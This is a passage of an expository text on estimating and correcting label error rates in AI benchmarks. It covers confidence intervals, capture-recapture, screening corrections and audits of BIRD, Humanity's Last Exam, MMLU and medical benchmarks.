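Suppose an audit of 200 items finds 8 label errors. The estimate is 4%, but another 200 items from the same benchmark would probably contain a different number of errors. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.3% to 6.7%. It works badly when errors are rare, and if the auditor finds none, its width is zero. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem by including every true error rate that is compatible with the observed count. With p for the share of errors in the sample, n for the sample size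 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

**( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )**

For 8 errors in 200, this gives 2.0% to 7.7%, so the label accuracy is probably between 92.3% and 98.0%.

| Errors found | Items checked | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 8 | 200 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 4% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
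| 80 | 2,000 | 4% | 3.2% to 5.0% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. The intervals are calculated as if the sample were a small part of the benchmark. If the auditor checks a fifth of all items, the correct interval is about 10% narrower.

Labels can contain errors even when an audit finds none. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Finding none in 100 therefore allows an error rate of up to about 3%, and in general the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. For the 60 fields found to be error-free in the French directories, the limit is 5%. The check of *EHR-BENCH* is more informative. It found 5 wrong labels in 400, which gives an interval for label accuracy of 97.1% to 99.5%.

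These intervals account only for sampling error, not for the auditor's mistakes, which can matter more. An auditor who sees the gold labels and overlooks half of the errors would find about 4 in the sample of 200 and report an error rate of 2% rather than 4%. Hiding the labels keeps the auditor from being swayed by them, but it doesn't help with errors that the auditor shares with the original annotators.

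Auditors also reject some correct labels, which inflates the estimated error rate when most labels are right. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong, and the auditor judges 95% of the wrong labels and 95% of the right ones correctly. The auditor then correctly rejects 3.8% of all labels, wrongly rejects another 4.8%, and reports an error rate of 8.6%. Checking every rejected label a second time removes most of the wrong rejections.

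Some items will remain unresolved, and the auditor should report them separately. With 8 errors and 6 unresolved items in 200, the share of wrong labels in the sample is between 4% and 7%.

Clustered errors also make the interval too narrow. If a benchmark has ten questions about each document, misreading one document can lead to several wrong labels. Suppose an auditor draws 20 documents and checks all ten questions on each, and the correlation between errors within a document is 0.2. The 200 items are then equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the interval around 4% widens to roughly 1% to 11%. Checking one question from each of 200 documents avoids this problem.

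### Weighting agreed and disputed items

After double annotation, the disputed items usually contain more errors than the agreed ones, so an auditor may want to check a larger fraction of them. To estimate overall accuracy, the auditor must then weight the accuracy found in each group by that group's share of the benchmark.

In the earlier example of two annotators who are each 90% accurate, 2,000 items split into 1,640 agreed and 360 disputed. Suppose the auditor checks 100 final labels from each group and finds 1 error among the agreed items and 10 among the disputed ones. The estimated label error rate is

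0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 10% = 2.6%

Pooling the two samples would give 11 errors in 200, or 5.5%. This is twice the weighted estimate because disputed items make up half of the combined sample but less than a fifth of the benchmark. Santhoshkumar's 97.1% for TamilEOT is the same kind of weighted figure.

Although the agreed items contain few errors, they account for most of the uncertainty in the 2.6% estimate because they make up so much of the benchmark. If the auditor had found no errors in the 100 agreed items, a 3% error rate among them would still be possible, and that alone would add 2.5 points to the total. In this example, the best split of 200 checks is about 120 agreed items and 80 disputed ones.

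Checking agreed items is also the only way to find shared errors. In the version of the example with traps, 119 of the 1,658 agreed labels are wrong, so an auditor who recognises the traps would expect to find about seven errors in every 100 agreed labels checked.

### Audit samples in practice

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 dataset publications and found that audits rarely meet these standards. They collected 80 published error rates, 64 of which came from checking part of a dataset. The median sample was 200 items, and the median error rate was 6%. An audit with those figures has an interval of 3.5% to 10.2%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly clean benchmark from a poor one.

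None of the publications gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many used round numbers such as 100 or 200, or a fixed percentage of the dataset. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing a confidence interval. With 500 items, the interval for an estimated error rate of 6% would be 4.2% to 8.4%.

The survey, published in 2024, used a catalogue of datasets from November 2022, so it doesn't cover newer benchmarks such as HLE. It includes only text datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues expect these datasets to be better than average. One person did all the coding for the survey, though with several rounds of checking.

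The case of TACRED suggests that a larger sample is not enough to make an estimate accurate. TACRED is a dataset for classifying relations between people, organisations and other things named in a text. After adjudication, its makers checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. A later study checked every item and put the rate at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for large samples, but the 95% confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 items is 4.4% to 10.1%, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference. If the 300 items were a random sample, the two groups must have judged the labels differently, and the original checkers would probably have reached a similar figure from 3,000 items, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

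Another early audit of TACRED suggested that about half of the labels were wrong. Its sample was smaller and not random, and its estimate was twice the error rate found in the later full count.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* offers a cleaner comparison because the same research group first sampled the collection of scanned documents and later reviewed all of it. The error rate was 8.1% in the sample, which contained 1,000 training documents from each of 16 categories, and 8.97% in the full review of the training documents. The gap is small but larger than the sampling error of about 0.4 points.

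The audit suggests two reasons why reviewing a whole category can catch label errors that checking single documents misses. People who review a whole category see more documents near its boundaries, and some inconsistencies show up only across many documents. For example, two press releases with different labels may each look acceptable to a checker who sees only one of them. An auditor can reduce this problem by looking at other documents of the same type before judging a sampled one.

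### Capture–recapture

Two reviewers who search the labels independently can estimate how many errors both missed. George Pólya described the problem using two proofreaders who read the same text. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors.

The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, which suggests that the second reviewer finds half of all errors. If the 30 errors on the second list are half of the total, the total is 60, and 10 errors remain unseen. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ errors on the two lists and m on both,

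**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60**

In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the original label error rate would be 6%, and correcting the 50 known errors would leave 1%.

Biologists use the same calculation to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen's 1896 estimate of fish in the Limfjord and, independently, Lincoln's 1930 estimate of waterfowl. The method applies to any search by two people for a finite number of things.

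A common variant, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 41 × 31 / 21 − 1 = 59.5. It still works when the lists have no errors in common, in which case the simple formula would divide by zero. Webster and Kemp show that these widely used estimates are often too small. If every possible total is assumed equally likely before seeing the lists, the average total given the lists is 62.8, or about 13 unseen errors instead of 10, with a standard deviation of about 7.

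The estimate is very unstable when the overlap is small. If the reviewers find 8 and 6 errors with 2 in common, the estimate is 24 errors. It would be 16 with 3 in common and 48 with only 1.

#### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The calculation assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to find an error the other reviewer found than one the other missed. This is usually false for label errors, because some are obvious and others require knowledge that neither reviewer has.

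Suppose there are 100 errors, and 40 of them rest on a misconception that both reviewers share, so neither can see them. The reviewers search the other 60 as before and produce the same lists of 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The estimate is again 60 errors, with 10 unseen, but there are actually 100, with 50 unseen. The counts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the lists can give the right estimate for both.

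The estimate is also too low when some errors are just harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones that each has a 20% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds 55 errors on average, and about 42.5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71. Together, the reviewers find about 67.5 errors, so they would conclude that only about four remain, when more than 32 do. This problem is likely when two language models review the labels, because their mistakes are correlated.

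Checking a small random sample of the items that neither reviewer flagged helps estimate how many errors both missed. The benchmark of 1,000 items has 950 such items. If 10 of them contain errors, a sample of 200 should include about two. If 50 do, it should include ten or eleven. The person checking will find these errors only if they don't share the reviewers' misconception.

#### False complaints and missing overlap

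False complaints raise the estimate. If each reviewer adds ten complaints about correct labels, and none of these complaints appear on both lists, the lists grow to 50 and 40 while the overlap stays at 20. The estimate rises from 60 to 100. Reviewers should therefore settle every complaint before counting.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked formalization of the Riemann hypothesis, gives a rule for the case where one list is complete and correct. The estimate is then too high by a factor of one over the other list's precision, so if 80% of the entries on that other list are real, the estimate is 25% too high.

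The study also describes a case where the two lists overlap too little. An earlier project had extracted citations by label and by name, and only 21.4% of those found by label were also found by name. Because an author needs to cite something only one way, a citation found by label is less likely to appear by name as well, and this inflated the estimated total. The estimate would also be too high if two reviewers divided the work, with one concentrating on mathematics and the other on law.

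An audit report has to include the number of errors both reviewers found, as well as each reviewer's total. If it gives only the totals, say 40 errors for one reviewer and 30 for the other, the number of distinct errors found could be anywhere from 40 to 70, and readers can't use the formula. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for cases in which inspectors didn't record how many defects they both found, but notes that this information should make the estimate more precise.

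#### Several partial searches

When many people each check part of a dataset, auditors can estimate how many errors remain by adapting a method for estimating the number of species in an area. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses one such estimator, called Chao92. The more often new checks find errors that nobody has seen before rather than known ones, the more errors probably remain.

Suppose workers report errors 100 times, and the reports concern 60 different items, 20 of which have only one report. The simplest version of the estimator uses the share of single reports, 20 / 100 = 20%, to estimate the chance that the next report would concern a new item. The 60 known errors are then about 80% of those that could be found, so the estimated total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The full estimator adds a correction because some errors are easier to find than others.

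*A Data Quality Metric* argues for the species method because errors are often too rare for a small sample to measure, and cleaning the sample perfectly is expensive. Sampling does have these disadvantages, but a random sample has a known margin of error and gives every item the same chance of being checked. The species method can miss errors that no worker can recognise, and it assumes that workers never report a correct label as wrong.

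### Correcting the count from an automatic screen

A *screen* is an automatic rule that flags labels likely to be wrong. The share of labels it flags is not the label error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some correct labels. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to correct for both in medical screening. The share of items flagged is made up of the errors that the screen catches and the correct labels that it flags by mistake:

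flagged = e × hit rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate

Solving for e gives

**e = (flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)**

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) applied this to BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Each gold label is a query, and the grader compares its results with those of the model's query. One question asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. The gold query returns only one account, although several satisfy the conditions.

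SALUS screens for label errors by having four language models write a query for every question. It then applies 44 rules, such as comparing the results with those of the gold query or checking that a "how many" question leads to a count. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree with one another, much as Dawid and Skene's model does for annotators. SALUS then uses the 500 tasks with the clearest verdicts to train a second stage, which learns how reliable each language model is on each kind of query. Screening all 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set costs about $51.

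On the version of BIRD released in November 2025, SALUS flagged 571 of the tasks, or 37.2%. Zhou and colleagues had a random sample of 200 tasks checked by hand, and on these SALUS had a hit rate of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.09. The corrected estimate is

e = (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) = 0.366

or about 37%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. The correction barely changes the figure because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At this error rate, SALUS would miss about 79 wrong queries and flag about 87 correct ones.

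The correction matters much more when errors are rare. If only 2% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, the same screen would flag 10.5% of all labels, and more than four in five flags would be mistaken. The corrected estimate would also depend heavily on the measured false-alarm rate. A rate of 9% measured on about 130 correct tasks has an interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The formula gives an error rate of about 7% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and a negative number if it is 15%.

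#### Using the hand-checked sample directly

The published rates and F1 score for the November 2025 release correspond to these counts in the hand-checked sample:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold query wrong | 59 | 10 | 69 |
| Gold query right | 12 | 119 | 131 |
| Total | 71 | 129 | 200 |

The estimate without any screen is an error rate of 34.5% (69 errors in 200 tasks), with a Wilson interval of 28% to 41%. The corrected SALUS estimate has an interval just as wide, so running the screen on the other 1,334 tasks added almost no precision.

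Because the 200 tasks are a random sample, an auditor can combine the two more precisely by treating flagged and unflagged tasks like the disputed and agreed items above. In the sample, 83.1% of the flagged tasks and 7.8% of the unflagged ones are wrong. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the full set gives 0.372 × 83.1% + 0.628 × 7.8% = 35.8%, with an interval of roughly 31% to 40%, about a third narrower than the interval from the sample alone.

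The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the hand-checked items are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues also assembled a larger test set of 298 tasks, including 109 errors they found by comparing two versions of BIRD. The set contains 166 errors (56%), but that share reflects how they chose the tasks and is not an estimate for BIRD. Having so many errors also raises the share of flags that are correct, which was 91% in this set and 81% in the random sample from the same version. Hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on the share of errors in this way, but they do depend on the kind of error. SALUS caught 127 of 134 plainly wrong queries but only 4 of 7 errors caused by inconsistent data, because all four language models used the same flawed database.

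All these estimates assume that the hand check is correct. Two doctoral students independently judged each of the 298 tasks. They agreed on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.73, and two professors settled the disagreements. The team also compared its verdicts with published lists of BIRD errors and re-examined any that differed. This would have exposed some shared errors, but only on tasks in those lists.

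### Errors that survived BIRD's expert revision

Zhou and colleagues first checked their random sample of 200 tasks in an older version of BIRD and found errors in 68 (34%). In November 2025, the BIRD team released a revision after a quality review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers, who also used a year of community feedback. The revision changed only 21 of the 68 errors (31%) and left the other 47 as they were.

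Changing a task doesn't necessarily fix its error. If the revision had corrected all 21 and introduced no new errors, the revised sample would have contained 47 errors (23.5%), but the counts above show 69. At least 22 of these must be faulty tasks that the revision changed without fixing, correct tasks that it made faulty, or faulty tasks that the first hand check missed. The figures don't show how many of each there were.

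The number of corrections is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the revised labels. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions whose gold queries differ in 475 tasks, almost a third of the set. Yet their corrected estimate of the label error rate fell only from 39% to 37%, well within the margin of error.

Published error rates for BIRD range from 7% to over 50%. According to Zhou and colleagues, NL2SQL-BUGs found 106 errors (6.9%), while the team that built the auditing tool SQLDriller found 768 by hand (50.1%). Jin and colleagues report an error rate of 52.8% in a smaller subset of BIRD.

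Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in methods and in definitions of an error. Their own broad definition includes ambiguous questions, inconsistent data and misleading hints as well as wrong queries. However, at least 36 of the 68 errors in their sample were plainly wrong queries, and counting only these still gives an error rate of at least 18%.

Differences in how audits search for errors probably explain much of the remaining variation. NL2SQL-BUGs used language models to look for errors, and people then examined the results. If people examine only what a model has flagged, the errors it misses are not counted, so the measured error rate is a lower limit. Before comparing two error rates, a reader should check whether both audits examined every kind of item, including those that looked fine.

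### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI selected the questions. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts to write a question that leading models couldn't answer, about 13,000 succeeded. Expert review reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the two organizations chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set. They also invited corrections from the public after the release.

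The first step can greatly increase the error rate. As a rough illustration, if 3% of the 70,000 had wrong answers and nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. The later reviews would then have to remove them.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an outside audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers incorrect or misleading. It counted answers that directly conflict with peer-reviewed research.

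One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the gold label is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. The gold label is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and an ampoule must be used immediately.

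The makers replied with their own expert review, and Phan and colleagues consider its one-dissenter rule close to FutureHouse's method.

| Check | Questions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, one dissenter | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
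| Phan and colleagues, main figure | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after several reviews | 18% |

The results of the two reviews are much closer than their headline figures, which are 11 points apart. The choice of rule accounts for 7 of those points. The remaining 4 are about as large as FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two reviews covered somewhat different questions.

Judging which rule is more accurate is harder. If three experts each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one of them objects to 14% of those questions, while two or more object to fewer than 1%. A one-dissenter rule can therefore produce many false alarms. Requiring more dissenters can miss real errors on a benchmark of very specialised questions, where perhaps only one of the reviewers knows the relevant research. FutureHouse's test is biased towards finding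 errors, because a determined search on an obscure subject can often find a paper that conflicts with a correct answer. Asking the reviewers to settle each disputed question with evidence would be more informative than counting their votes.

Even the lowest of these figures is far too high for a benchmark that should distinguish between models a few points apart. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' written solutions to physics problems, found a similar problem in another subject. Of the 99 HLE questions it reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. All 99 were text questions that required several steps of reasoning and had exact answers, so the 16% applies to questions of that kind and not to physics in HLE as a whole.

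The larger re-examination by Zhai and colleagues doesn't settle the rate for the whole benchmark either, because it left more than a quarter of the questions uncertain.

FutureHouse has since released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that passed its checks. HLE's makers have also produced a smaller set, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The 18% and 29% figures don't apply to HLE-Diamond because both come from the old questions.

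Model scores give a rough upper limit on the benchmark's label error rate. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so at most about 22% of those labels can be wrong, unless the model often gave the same wrong answers as the key. It scored 58% on the knowledge questions, so by the same reasoning up to about 42% of those labels could be wrong. An audit sample would therefore be most useful there.

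## Dividing recorded mistakes between model and annotator

A *recorded mistake* is an item on which the model's answer differs from the gold label. Some of these mistakes are the model's fault and others are the annotators' fault. For the best models, annotator errors can account for more than half, so anyone who reads through recorded mistakes to learn what a model can't do needs to know the proportions.

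### The annotators' share

Annotators cause a recorded mistake when the label is wrong and the model is right. Such items make up a fraction ec of the benchmark, and all recorded mistakes make up a fraction 1 − s. If label errors are unrelated to the model, c equals a, and dividing the first fraction by the second gives

**annotators' share = ae / (1 − s)**

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 98% answers 10,000 four-option questions, 3% of which have wrong labels. The earlier formula for random errors gives it a recorded score of 95.08%, which means 492 recorded mistakes. The model is right and the label is wrong on 294 of these (60%). The model is wrong and the label is right on 194, and on the other 4 both are wrong but give different answers.

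| True accuracy of the model | Annotators' share with 3% label errors | Annotators' share with 6% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 13% |
| 90% | 21% | 36% |
| 95% | 37% | 54% |
| 98% | 60% | 75% |
| 99% | 75% | 86% |

Label errors account for more than half of a model's recorded mistakes roughly when the model's true failure rate is lower than the label error rate. Recorded mistakes are therefore mostly the model's own when it is weak and mostly due to wrong labels when it is very strong.

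If label errors are concentrated on hard questions, c is lower than a and the formula no longer holds. The annotators' share is still at most e/(1 − s), because c can't exceed 1. With 3% label errors, annotators can be responsible for at most 10% of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 70%.

In a small Dutch benchmark, the share grew with the quality of the answers. Van Noord and Voors (2026) describe the benchmark in *The Shared Word*. They wrote puzzles in which three clues point to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Three models and one person answered the 200 test puzzles, and van Noord and Voors checked by hand every answer that the grader had marked wrong.

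| Who answered | Marked wrong | In fact also correct | Annotators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model | 188 | 0 | 0% |
| The best human solver | 79 | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3 | 11% |

The counts are too small to measure any of these shares well, but the order is the one the formula predicts.

### A blind review

To measure the share directly, an auditor has people judge a sample of the recorded mistakes without telling them which answer is the gold label. A reviewer who knows may defer to the key, or to a model with a strong reputation. The procedure has five steps:

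1. Draw a random sample of the recorded mistakes, or take all of them if there are few.
2. Put the gold label and the model's answer next to each question in random order and in the same format. A long explanation beside a bare number would give the model away.
3. Have two reviewers independently decide whether the question has an answer at all, and if so whether the first answer is right, the second, both or neither.
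4. Have a third person, who also doesn't know which answer is which, settle the disagreements by consulting sources.
5. Reveal where each answer came from and count the verdicts.

Step 3 starts by checking the question because nobody can judge an answer to a question that makes no sense. Gema and colleagues used the same order for MMLU-Redux, their re-checked set of MMLU questions. Their protocol separates unclear questions and options from faults in the answer key.

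Suppose a model has a recorded score of 90% on 2,000 items, and reviewers judge 100 of its 200 recorded mistakes.

| Verdict | Mistakes in the sample | Label error? | What correction does to the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, key right | 52 | No | Nothing |
| Key wrong, model right | 24 | Yes | Adds a point |
| Both acceptable | 10 | Yes, the key is incomplete | Adds a point |
| Both wrong | 8 | Yes | Nothing, though another model may gain |
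| Unanswerable | 6 | Yes | Removes the item |

The model gave an acceptable answer in 34 of the 100 recorded mistakes, so the annotators' share is 34%. A larger share, 48%, have a label error. Readers of reports on such reviews often have to check which of the two figures is given.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and an auditor can estimate how many by adding control items whose right answers are known. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, did this for image benchmarks. A volunteer judged image labels without seeing any model's answers, and on the control images missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. In one group of images from the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, the volunteer found 41% of the labels wrong. Dividing by 10/14, the share of wrong control labels the volunteer caught, raises the estimate to about 57%. The interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because there were so few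 controls.

### Two earlier analyses

In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Christopher Manning sorted a sample of one program's mistakes by cause in this way, though without the blinding. The task is to label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on, and the best programs were right on about 97% of words. The gold label was wrong in 15.5% of the sampled mistakes. In another 28%, the annotators had been inconsistent or had no clear standard to follow, and in 12% the right label was unclear from the context.

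The annotators' share is therefore 15.5% if only plain errors count and 55.5% if all three groups do. The larger figure supports Manning's conclusion that much of the remaining progress would have to come from better annotation. The sample couldn't show how often the program had repeated a wrong label, which is likely when a program is trained and tested on the same inconsistent annotations.

For *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), trained annotators re-checked about 5,000 of the examples in the relation dataset TACRED that were hardest for a large group of models. More than half needed a new label. Correcting the labels raised the models' average F1 on the test set from 62.1% to 70.1%, so label errors had accounted for about 8 points of apparent model error.

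The "more than half" figure applies only to the hardest examples. Selecting hard examples also affects the 8-point figure, because the re-check left out most of the examples on which most models matched the gold label. It would therefore have missed many wrong labels that gave the models undeserved credit.

### Why some successes need review too

*One-sided correction* means fixing labels only where the grader marked the model wrong. The model can then gain points but never lose any. In terms of the earlier identity, s − a = e(m − c), the correction adds back the ec points that the model lost to wrong labels and leaves in place the em points that it gained from them:

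**score after one-sided correction = a + em**

The result is too high by em, however carefully the reviewers worked.

In the example of 2,000 items, the 100 reviewed mistakes represent all 200 recorded mistakes, so the auditor doubles the review's counts. This gives the model 68 more correct answers and removes 12 unanswerable items, which raises the score from 90.0% to 94.0%. If 2% of the 1,800 answers recorded as correct are actually wrong, because the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the model should also lose credit for 36 answers. Its score would then be 92.2%, a little over half the original increase.

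When an item is recorded as a success, the model's answer matches the key, so a reviewer has no second answer to compare. Showing only one answer would reveal that the item was recorded as a success, so the auditor can add a plausible alternative, such as another model's answer.

The successes also need the larger sample. They make up 90% of the benchmark in this example, so an error of one percentage point in the rate of undeserved successes shifts the corrected score by about 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the same error in the annotators' share of recorded mistakes. The best split of 300 reviews is about 80 mistakes and 220 successes, although most of the successes will turn out to be deserved.

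One-sided correction doesn't have this bias when the only faults are incomplete keys, because those never give undeserved credit.

#### How much difference it made on ImageNet-Hard

Guo scored the same models in both ways. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the classifier CLIP failed to identify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half come from ImageNet, whose validation images another team has since relabeled from scratch, marking every noticeable object. By those labels, ImageNet-Hard's key had no correct answer for 32% of the images Guo could check.

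The table gives the scores of the best of 103 models.

| Scoring rule | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old answers and also accept the new labels | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Accept only the new labels | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

The first rule can only add points, and it raises the score by 8. The second rule can also take points away, and under it the model gains only 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.2 to 2.2. Under the second rule, the model gained credit for 26% of its recorded mistakes, worth about 9.3 points, and lost credit for 13% of its recorded successes, worth about 8.4.

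The two rows cover different images because the second rule leaves out 697 images in which the relabelers found no ImageNet category. The omission doesn't explain the contrast, because the new labels add no answers for those 697 images and all of the one-sided gain comes from the other 4,767. On those 4,767 alone, the first rule would have raised the score from 64.3% to about 73.5%.

The two starting scores also imply that the model matched the old label on about half of the 697 images, although the relabelers didn't see that object in them. The model may have learned the habits of ImageNet's original annotators, or the relabelers may have missed some objects. Two separate relabelings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the corrected scores also contain errors.

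### Reviewing only some models' mistakes

Corrections can also unfairly favor one model. If an auditor reviews only one model's mistakes and accepts its valid alternative answers, that model gains points while other models' equally good answers are still marked wrong. Adding the accepted answers to the answer key and rescoring every model helps only those other models that gave the same answers.

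Van Noord and Voors recognized this after their first review, which had covered three models and one person. Their experiments had produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so they next reviewed only the 532 unreviewed answers that occurred at least six times, and accepted three. They added these three and four from the first review to the key and rescored all the models, but the scores changed little.

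The cutoff of six still favors some models slightly. Each model saw every puzzle six times, with the clues in different orders, so a model that always gave the same unusual answer reached the cutoff on its own. A model that gave a valid alternative only once or twice may not have had that answer reviewed. For a leaderboard, an auditor could limit this problem by reviewing a random sample of each model's remaining mistakes and reporting how many are valid answers.

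### A medical audit with a defender for the key

Another safeguard is to have a reviewer argue for the published answer. In the audit in *From Small to Large*, a second AI reviewer defended each published answer that the AI auditor had flagged. The audit covered the 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, the 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 chosen at random from the 1,448 that all twelve answered correctly. The researchers shuffled the three groups together. The auditor saw the published answer but not the models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging the published one.

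| Questions | Checked | Flagged by the auditor | Still flagged after the defense | Of these, key plainly wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 (13%) | 6 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 (61%) | 19 |
| All twelve models were right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faults are much more common among the questions that every model missed, but only 18% of those questions have a plainly wrong or outdated key. Most of the other flagged questions are ambiguous or have a second defensible answer.

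The defender rescued only 11 of 136 keys. Either the auditor was usually right, or an instruction to defend the key is a weak test. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of agreement among medical language models, gives some reason to suspect that the test is weak. Instructing models to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A defender that could consult medical sources would probably be a better check than one given only an instruction.

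The audit checked recorded successes using the 60 questions that all the models answered correctly. Finding no errors in 60 questions still allows an error rate of up to 5%, or about 72 of the 1,448 questions. The auditor is also a language model, and no clinician reviewed the flags. If all twelve models gave the same wrong answer as the key, the auditor may well agree with them.

The researchers then removed all 125 flagged questions, which raised every model's score by two to three points. This correction was close to one-sided, because they had mostly audited questions that models failed and left 2,464 of the 3,076 questions unchecked. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, had been marked wrong on 106 of the removed questions and right on 19.

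DeepSeek V4 Pro was tied with Flash before the questions were removed, but fell slightly behind afterwards because it had been marked right on 28 of them. The order of the twelve models otherwise stayed the same.

### When every model rejects the key

Reviewing mistakes one by one is slow, so auditors often use models to decide where to look. The simplest screen flags a question when several models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Yue and Vance applied this screen to 5,406 MMLU questions with twelve models. According to EconoTimes, all twelve chose the same non-key answer on 69 questions. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all of them. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option on the other.

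At least 91% of the flags were therefore real label errors. But 85 of the same questions had keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of those keys. The screen missed the other 51, or 60% of the 85.

Unanimity is a strict condition, which explains both results. If each model independently gave the right answer on 93% of the wrongly keyed questions, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them. Adding more models makes false alarms rarer, but also makes it more likely that at least one model will agree with a wrong key and the error will be missed.

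The count of 63 therefore underestimates the number of wrong keys. It gives a label error rate of 1.2%, while adding the 51 missed errors brings the count to 114, or 2.1%. If both searches covered all 5,406 questions, the capture–recapture formula gives a total of about 158, or 2.9%. Even that is probably too low, because experts and models are likely to find the same obvious errors. The published MMLU-Redux estimate of 6.49% isn't comparable, because it also includes unclear questions and options.

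Correcting only the errors this screen finds is another one-sided correction. Fixing the 61 keys would raise all twelve models' scores by 1.1 points. Correcting a wrong key lowers a model's score only if the model matched that key, and any such keys are among the 51 errors the screen missed.

#### Unanimity among weaker or similar models

Yue and Vance's high success rate depends on their models and benchmark. *Unanimously Wrong* examined questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. On three medical benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers differed from the answer key, compared with 79% on MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark.

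The key is probably right in some of these cases. On MedQA, one of the three benchmarks, the eight candidates unanimously contradicted the key on about 8% of all questions. *From Small to Large* tested twelve models from six providers, and only 12 of 1,273 MedQA questions (0.9%) were missed by all twelve. For most of the 8%, then, at least one capable model probably agrees with the key, so it is more likely that the eight candidates made the same mistake than that the key is wrong.

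When every model's answer differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the key, but it doesn't show what the right answer is, even when most of them give the same answer. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same non-key answer. The AI reviewers upheld a complaint about 59 of these, and the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' on only 45.

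#### Benchmarks built from model failures

Some benchmark makers unintentionally run the same screen by keeping only the items that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was built this way.

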